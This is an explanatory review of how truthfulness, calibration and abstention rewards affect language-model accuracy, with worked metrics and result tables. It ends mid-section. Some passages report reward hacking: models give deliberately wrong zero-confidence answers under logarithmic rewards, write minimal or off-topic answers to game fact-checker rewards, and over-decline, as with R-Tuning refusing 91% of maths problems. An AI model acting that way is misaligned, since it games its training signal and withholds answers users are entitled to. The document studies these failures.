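# Testing Whether Training for Truthfulness or Calibration Makes Language Models More Accurate on Hard-to-Verify Claims

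## What would count as an improvement in accuracy?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to look things up, but they sometimes produce falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, that are as fluent as true statements.

Developers have tried to reduce errors by changing what training rewards and penalises. Some methods reward a model when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Others penalise false answers, and one family of proposals would have a model give original records more weight than statements from trusted institutions. It is hard to establish whether any of this makes a model right more often, especially on claims that nobody can readily check. One difficulty is that "truthful" can mean several different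 things.

### How a language model comes to state facts

Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The training objective is the quantity these adjustments are meant to improve. For pretraining it is usually cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write as the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a stretch of real text. The loss on a single word is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

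That formula doesn't refer to truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no true-or-false labels, so a false sentence counts as a good example of text just as a true one does. Models still learn many facts this way, because correct continuations, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", appear repeatedly in the text.

A model is likely to make errors on facts that appear only once in its training text. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets by the pet's birthday. The photographs contain no pattern to learn, so even the best program will make errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes.

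Later stages of training change how the model behaves. Typically, people or a model standing in for them score whole answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes that this makes the model more useful but also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever is asking. Many of the objectives meant to improve truthfulness are also used in these stages.

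### What "more truthful" can mean

A developer who reports that a model has become more truthful may mean that it gives more correct answers, that it gives fewer wrong ones, that its stated confidence is a better guide to its errors, or that it less often says what it does not believe. A model can give fewer wrong answers simply by answering fewer questions.

That last property is honesty, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. For each factual statement, they pressured the model, for instance by asking for text in which the truth would be inconvenient, and then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They measured honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the neutral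 answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models and their scores are now out of date, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies. A model that sincerely repeats a common mistake is honest but wrong, and training it never to lie would not correct the mistake. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

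A model may also have no belief to be honest about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a statement can be true, false or neither for a given model. Researchers label statements according to what people know, but the model's training data may not have covered the subject.

### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

The simplest way to measure accuracy is to give the model a list of questions and have a grader, either a person or a program, check its responses against an answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the common scheme of marking each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know, is called abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) warns that a grader that requires an exact match may mark a valid answer wrong because its wording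 is missing from the key.

Suppose a developer puts 1,000 questions to a model before and after some training meant to make it more truthful.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 480 |
| Wrong | 450 | 200 |
| Declined | 50 | 320 |
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 50% | 48% |
| Share right among attempted answers | 53% | 71% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) | 90% | 38% |

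Accuracy went down, while every other measure in the lower half of the table improved, some by a lot. A press release could truthfully present any of the three percentages as the main result.

The names of the metrics are also ambiguous, because papers define them differently. The hallucination rate in the table follows *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), although that paper also counts partly correct answers in the denominator. OpenAI uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and by that definition the rate would fall from 45% to 20%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct refusal as accurate. If a grader accepted every refusal here as correct, "accuracy" would rise from 55% to 80% on the same answers.

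Whether the trained model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the person asking. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a declined one earns nothing, and a wrong one loses L points. The model then scores 500 − 450L before training and 480 − 200L after. The two scores are equal at L = 0.08, so the trained model is better for anyone for whom a wrong answer does more than 8% as much harm as a right answer does good, which is most people. The exceptions are those who check every answer anyway and want as many leads as possible, since training lost them 20 good leads. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how the harm varies by contrasting an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator, which could do much more.

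None of this shows whether training added to the model's knowledge. The trained model declined 270 more questions. If training did nothing except withdraw answers, it withdrew 20 right ones and 250 wrong ones. Withdrawing 270 answers at random would have removed about 142 right ones, so the trained model withholds answers selectively. But the original model might have been able to do the same if prompted to answer only when confident. Yona and colleagues complain that many claims of reduced hallucination reflect only this kind of shift along an existing trade-off between avoiding errors and giving correct answers. They ask for evidence that the new method gives more correct answers than the old one at the same error rate.

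Another way to find out is to measure forced-answer accuracy, which separates knowledge from willingness to answer by making both models answer every question. Say the original model gets 5 of its 50 declined questions right when forced, for a total of 505. The trained model then has to get more than 25 of its 320 declined questions right to exceed that total. If it gets 60, training added knowledge or made existing knowledge easier to reach. If it gets 10, the model has become more cautious and slightly less able.

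Something similar happened with two real models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined the rest, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. By accuracy alone, the older model did better. Kalai and colleagues later ran both models under their own set-up and measured an accuracy of 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini. When they added an instruction that declining would earn nothing, so the models should always make their best guess, the ranking reversed, with GPT-5-mini at 21.8% and o4-mini at 20.2%. The models differed little in knowledge, but o4-mini had been much more willing to guess.

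Forcing a model to answer questions it declined also shows how well it chooses what to decline. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a small model that answers from retrieved documents was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, it was right on 11%, so most of its refusals avoided wrong answers.

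### Stated confidence

Many models can attach a probability to an answer instead of only giving or withholding it. A model is calibrated when those probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, about 70% of the claims it assigns a probability of 70% should be true.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes how to calculate it. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. For each bin, they find the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A bin with an average confidence of 85% in which 70% of answers were right has a gap of 15 percentage points. The result depends on how many bins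 the researchers choose and, according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), on how the answers are distributed across them.

A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence carries no information about which answers are right. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that says "60%" after every answer and is right 60% of the time. A user can't use its confidence to avoid the wrong ones.

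The Brier score partly reflects this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. For the model that always outputs 60%, the six answers in ten that are right each contribute 0.4² = 0.16 and the four that are wrong each contribute 0.6² = 0.36, which averages to 0.24.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. This makes the score attractive as a training reward.

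Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the standard way to take the score apart, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared difference between each probability the model states and how often it is right when it states that probability. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between those rates and the model's overall accuracy. It is high when the model's confident answers are right more often than its doubtful ones. Uncertainty is the model's overall accuracy multiplied by its error rate, and it does not depend on the stated probabilities.

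Three imaginary models show why it pays to look at the parts.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 60%, right 60% of the time | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Says 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and is right at those rates | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Always says 10%, right 10% of the time | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

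Moving from the top row to the middle one helps users, who can now rely on the 90% answers and look up the rest, but the model gets no more questions right. The model in the bottom row is useless as a source of facts, yet it has the best Brier score of the three because it is nearly always wrong and assigns its answers low confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a real example. LLaMA-3 got 23.1% of four-option questions right in Chinese, below the 25% expected from guessing, but its Brier score there was still nearly the best for any language except English.

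Kalai and colleagues point out that a model reporting 0% confidence on every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the maximum calibration error if they are all correct. A fall in calibration error or in the Brier score is therefore not evidence of more correct answers unless the study also reports accuracy.

Yona and colleagues call resolution "discrimination", meaning how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The published values they collected for real models mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model at 0.71 starts with a quarter of its answers wrong. Reducing that to 5% by declining doubtful questions means discarding 52% of its correct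 answers. Even at 0.85, the loss is about 28%. If these figures are representative, training that only teaches a model when to decline a question sacrifices many correct answers to reduce errors.

Good calibration does not suit every purpose, either. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, and practised alongside an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, while others saw overcautious ones from the same classifier. Only the people who saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated when they later worked alone. A cell-image classifier is very different from a chatbot, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best-calibrated output is the best one for the reader.

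### Authoritative and primary sources

Some training proposals aim to change how a model weighs evidence. An authoritative source is one people trust for its institutional standing, such as a health agency, an encyclopedia or an established newspaper. A primary source is an original record or first-hand report, such as a dataset, a laboratory notebook, a trial report or a document written at the time of the events.

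*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* illustrates the difference with an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that is asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. One version is dishonest because it thinks he is probably right but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman. Another is honest but wrong because it sincerely believes he is mistaken, since the Pope has said so. A third treats astronomical observations as better evidence than the Pope's word and says that Copernicus may be right, depending on how well his theory predicts new observations.

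The example favors the primary source because we already know how that dispute ended. But a primary source such as a notebook can record a faulty measurement, and an authoritative source such as a health agency may base its advice on hundreds of trial reports that a model has never seen. The categories also overlap, since a national statistics office is a trusted source that publishes original data. Jackson and colleagues drew their questions from what they call authoritative publications, which include both primary and secondary sources. Only conflict questions, on which authoritative and primary sources give different answers, can distinguish a preference for one from a preference for the other.

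A model's preference for one kind of source shows how it reaches its answers. Accuracy has to be measured separately, and there is some reason to expect that a model can have the preference without being right more often. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* trained models on one aspect of truth-seeking and tested them on another, and about half the time the training had no effect or made the results worse.

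### Kinds of hard-to-verify claim

Every measure of correctness above needs someone to know the right answer. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) describe an ideal check as one that tracks the truth, takes much less work than producing the answer, and cannot be fooled by a model trained against it. They find such checks only in areas like formal proof, games and running computer code. Elsewhere, claims are hard to verify for widely varying reasons.

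Some hard-to-verify claims are obscure but checkable. One example, from Yona and colleagues, is which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. A patient person could find the answer, so an answer key is possible. Most of the results above come from questions like this, which test memory more than judgement because careful reasoning can't recover a fact, such as a birthday, that the model never learned.

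Checking other claims takes expertise. Jackson and colleagues aim for questions that only a specialist could answer, such as the higher heating value of coal coke (24.8 million Btu per short ton, according to their key). A short number is easy to mark once the key exists, but grading a diagnosis or a legal argument requires an expert, and experts are expensive and make mistakes.

Some claims can't be settled yet, such as a forecast or the statement that a certain drug target is promising. Time or an experiment may eventually settle them, but until then nobody can measure a model's accuracy or calibration on them, because both measures compare what the model said with what turned out to be true. A developer can train on questions with known answers and hope that the improvement carries over. This is least likely if the training questions mostly tested memory, because judging an open scientific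 question requires weighing incomplete evidence.

Disputed claims are those on which competent judges have looked at the evidence and disagree. Researchers mostly leave them out. Ren and colleagues exclude questions whose answers are widely debated, Yona and colleagues set contested claims aside, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list them among the statements that a simple true-or-false test handles badly. Leaving them out makes experiments cleaner, but a preference for authoritative or primary sources would matter most on disputed claims. If a grader uses the majority view of experts as the answer key, a model that departs from it loses marks even if the majority is wrong.

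## What do truthfulness and calibration objectives reward, and what have they changed?

To train a model for truthfulness, developers need a way to grade its answers. They use an answer key for short questions and an automatic fact-checker for long answers. They have therefore tested truthfulness and calibration objectives almost entirely on questions with known answers, mostly mathematics problems and short factual questions. Forecasts are an exception, because developers can grade them once the outcome is known. If the answer key is wrong, the model learns the wrong answer.

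The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Most of the experiments below use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### The right-or-wrong reward

The simplest scoring rule gives 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Mehul Damani, who co-led work on an alternative, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that the model "naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

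*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in GRPO. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, one wrong and the other "I don't know". Both get the same score, so neither is above average, and training does not favor "I don't know" over the wrong answer. If a third answer is right, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less likely. In the paper's experiments, this reward soon reduced declined answers to almost none.

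Training with the plain reward also makes stated confidence less reliable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. After training with the plain reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time but gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

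Even so, the plain reward effectively raises accuracy on the kind of question it trains on. The same model had started at 39.7%. Almost any training on a task helps, if only because the model learns the format and how to use the material it gets. A fair baseline for a truthfulness objective is therefore a model trained on the same questions with the plain reward, and several reported gains shrink or disappear against that baseline.

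The improvement mostly did not carry over to six other test sets, where the model's accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.9% and its expected calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In long answers, reasoning models may even be less accurate than non-reasoning ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that the share of supported claims was 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B than for their non-reasoning counterparts. They suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is responsible, but they did not test this.

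### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues' alternative is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q².

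Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted square is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model scores highest, at p², when it states the true probability.

Because p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, less than a guess with calibrated confidence and even a small chance of being right. RLCR therefore trains a model to guess and report low confidence when it is unsure, rather than decline to answer.

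A drawback of the formula is that it gives the model the least incentive to improve on the questions it finds hardest. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the RLCR reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Either change adds 0.10 to the plain reward.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would meet questions it could not answer from the text. A program marked answers by exact string match. In a second experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, all with numerical answers so that a program could mark them almost perfectly. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later ran RLCR on other base models as a comparison for their own method.

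The table shows both sets of results. Each cell gives the figure under the plain reward, followed by the figure under RLCR. "Other questions" are test sets unlike the training data, including obscure factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Study and base model | Trained on | Accuracy, similar questions (%) | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions (%) | Calibration error, other questions |
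|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Same, OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7 → 61.3 | 0.38 → 0.09 | 50.8 → 49.3 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7 → 61.8 | 0.36 → 0.23 | 65.5 → 65.6 | 0.29 → 0.17 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 52.5 → 50.9 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 | 47.6 → 46.0 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
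| Same, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 | 47.2 → 51.0 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Same, Llama-8B | Mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 40.5 → 42.1 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| Same, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3 → 54.7 | 0.43 → 0.07 | 39.5 → 43.6 | 0.60 → 0.20 |

Calibration improved everywhere, usually by a lot, but accuracy on similar questions fell in all eight rows, by between 0.2 and 7.4 points. Several of these drops are small enough to be chance, since an accuracy of 63% measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Still, the fact that accuracy fell in every row suggests that the calibration term does reduce it slightly.

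On other questions, RLCR was more accurate than the plain reward in five rows and less accurate in three. In three of the five rows where RLCR did better, all from Lee and Lee, both rewards left the model less accurate than before training, but RLCR reduced accuracy less. Of the other two gains, only the 2.3 points in the top row is substantial, and it didn't recur when Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2 or Qwen3. The conference version of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) describes RLCR as improving calibration "with no loss in accuracy". This is a fair summary of some of the runs, but Lee and Lee's Llama model is a clear exception.

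Some lost accuracy is unrelated to what the model knows. Damani and colleagues also tried a version for mathematics in which the model first imitated 500 written analyses of uncertainty. It scored only 43.8% on other questions. Its responses showed that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put a stray number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised the score to 49.8%.

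The better calibration helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Damani and colleagues also improved calibration without changing the plain-reward model's answers, by training a separate model to predict whether those answers were right. This reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07, but on unfamiliar questions the error was higher than RLCR's (0.24 against 0.21).

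Better confidence estimates can also produce more right answers indirectly. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote, averaged over seven test sets. Generating several answers takes more computation, and the method works only if the model gives the right answer at least some of the time.

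### Reducing the cost to accuracy

Lee and Lee designed RL-ARC to keep RLCR's calibration without its loss of accuracy. The model gives two confidence figures, one for its answer and one for its reasoning. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the two figures. If the answer is wrong, it grows with the square of the model's confidence in its reasoning.

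With the extra penalties, the proof that honest confidence reports maximize reward no longer strictly holds. Stating slightly lower confidence in an answer reduces the expected penalty, so a model earns the highest expected reward by reporting a little less than the true probability. This bias may help models that are badly overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

After training on mathematics, all three models were more accurate on mathematics with RL-ARC than with RLCR, but less accurate than with the plain reward. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.5% with RL-ARC, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% with the plain reward. In the same order, Qwen3-8B scored 66.1%, 66.0% and 66.6%, and the Llama model scored 56.7%, 52.1% and 59.5%. RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy lost under RLCR for Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama model, but little of it for Qwen3-8B. Its calibration error on mathematics was lower than RLCR's for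 all three models.

The same study is one of the few to test whether training on checkable questions helps with obscure facts. Lee and Lee gave the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-7B questions from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the last of which is based on real search queries. All three have answer keys, but most questions are about things a small model has rarely or never seen.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one |
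|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Plain reward | 40.3% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 40.2% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 41.2% | 0.19 | 0.54 |

RL-ARC improved accuracy by about one point over the plain reward. Calibration error fell by two-thirds, but the last column stayed close to chance. The model mostly learned to be less confident in all its answers, which warns readers that it is often wrong but gives them little help in identifying the 40% of answers that are right.

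### When a confidence reward produces deliberate mistakes

RLCR's guarantee depends on the Brier score being small compared with the reward for a right answer. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. If a model states confidence q, say its reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. When its answer has probability p of being right and it states q = p, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

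A larger bonus for right answers would not fully solve this. Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as the most by which the calibration penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence, p. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

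The problem appeared in a guessing game. The model saw up to five numbers from 0 to 4, drawn from an unknown distribution, and had to predict the next one or, if unsure, answer −1 with zero confidence. With the Brier reward, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it answered −1 to nearly everything, so its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. The logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%.

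Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the collapse on ordinary datasets. They compared more than a dozen rewards, using three small models and questions from mathematics and HotpotQA, all with checkable answers. In one dataset they removed two paragraphs at random from each HotpotQA question, which made the question harder whenever a missing paragraph was relevant. Qwen 2.5 3B then had these accuracies:

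| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right-or-wrong plus Brier (the RLCR formula) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right-or-wrong plus Brier at double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right-or-wrong plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the weight of the Brier term makes the expected reward for honestly reported confidence 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect from a model that gives up when it is unlikely to be right. Some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. These abstentions do little harm to a person who sees the confidence figure, but they look like a loss of ability when only right answers are counted.

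Training results didn't always match the theory. The double-weight Brier reward and the logarithmic reward both reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a harder set of mathematics problems, but the double-weight Brier reward barely reduced accuracy on an easier set. One formula that Tan and colleagues had proved safe lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions from 53% to 33%. The proof applies to an ideal learner, and actual training can go wrong for other reasons.

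Tan and colleagues also built a family of safe rewards that push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. These mostly worked as designed, so a developer can choose which way a model will err. None of them reliably raised accuracy. On the standard HotpotQA questions, models trained with the seven safe calibration rewards were between 64.4% and 65.5% accurate, slightly below the 65.7% achieved with the plain reward.

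### Rewarding abstention

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence as a number, but many users would rather the model declined to answer when unsure. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is better than declining only if p is above 0.5.

Other reward values would set a different threshold for answering. In a scheme from Kalai and colleagues that Tan and colleagues build on, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering improves the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. A 90% threshold requires a deduction of 9 points. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a much lower threshold. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong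 answer, so a guess is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

The two kinds of objective are closely related. In a quiz with threshold t, the model answers only if its stated confidence is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz scores over every possible t gives a confidence reward that a model can't raise by misstating its confidence. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average is exactly the RLCR formula. RLCR therefore trains on all thresholds at once, while TruthRL trains on only one.

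Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three others. All the questions had reference answers, and another language model did the grading. In some tests the models relied on memory, and in others they also received retrieved documents. The figures below are averages over the four benchmarks, as shares of all questions. (Wei and colleagues call the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate.)

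| Base model and setting | Untrained: right / wrong | Plain reward: right / wrong | TruthRL: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, memory only | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen, memory only | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

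Wrong answers fell sharply, but accuracy rose above the untrained model's in only one of four settings, and in every setting it was 6 to 10 points below what the plain reward achieved. The paper's headline drop in wrong answers, from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from Llama on CRAG with documents. Accuracy there rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, compared with 60.3% under the plain reward.

For most purposes the exchange is still a good one. Llama with documents gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions when trained with TruthRL than with the plain reward. TruthRL is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 27% as much harm as a right answer does good. The withholding was also selective, since right answers made up only about a fifth of the net reduction in answers and would have made up about half if the model had withheld answers at random. On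 a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% of the time, while the plain-reward model got nearly all of them wrong.

Damani and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether this kind of training adds to what a model knows. In a run included only for comparison, they gave Qwen2.5-7B 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is TruthRL's reward on a different scale. When they told the model at test time never to decline, its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the plain reward, and on other questions it was 54.0%, against 53.9%. The reward changed when the model chose to answer but had little effect on how many questions it could answer correctly.

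Wei and colleagues tried other rewards for declining to answer, using Llama on CRAG with documents. With −0.5, which makes answering worthwhile above a 25% chance of being right, the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong. With +0.5, which raises that threshold to 75%, it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. They conclude that 0 is best, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, scores responses exactly as the reward with 0 for declining does, so it favours that setting. A hospital might prefer the model trained with +0.5 because it gives fewer wrong answers.

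### Declining too much

An objective that rewards abstention can lead a model to decline questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case with an older method called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was right, and trained the model to imitate the reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting Llama model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training.

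TruthRL avoids this partly because GRPO compares answers to the same question. Declining scores below a right answer and above a wrong one, so it becomes less probable if any answer in the group is right and more probable if all the attempts are wrong. Declining is therefore rewarded less often as the model improves. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model declined only 2.7% of the questions and got 84.6% right. Wei and colleagues also tried giving extra credit for declining questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This made the results slightly worse, which they attributed to the list of questions going out of date during training.

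Damani and colleagues object that a model trained to decline hard questions may stop attempting them, and it can't learn to solve problems it never tries. This would matter most for questions that careful reasoning could settle. *UCPO* proposes one remedy for badly balanced uncertainty rewards. It scores declined and attempted answers separately, then adjusts the weight on uncertainty based on the model's progress and each question's difficulty.

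### Long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, so a single right-or-wrong mark can't show how many of them are correct. Researchers instead use automatic fact-checkers. Chen and colleagues used one called VeriScore, in which a language model splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each, and labels each claim as supported or not. Precision is the share of claims labeled as supported.

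Early work used such scores to pick the better of two answers. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The model learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the slow fact-checker has to run only once.

Chen and colleagues repeated the approach as a baseline with Llama-3.1-8B. They generated ten answers to each question and picked a pair that differed greatly in precision but by no more than about 10% in length. Without the length limit, the model would have learned to be brief, because answers with fewer false claims tend to be shorter. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 25.7. The answers themselves got worse, however. Another model preferred them to the original model's answers only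 37.8% of the time.

In reinforcement learning the model keeps generating new answers, so it has more chances to find shortcuts. If the reward is precision, one correct sentence gets the same perfect score as an answer with 50 correct claims and is much easier to write. Also rewarding the number of correct claims creates another shortcut, which is to write about something else. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

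Their eventual reward had three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. The "+1" in the first term already discourages very short answers, because an answer with one claim, if correct, scores 0.5 on that term, while an answer with fifty correct claims and no incorrect ones scores 0.98. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

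They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations:

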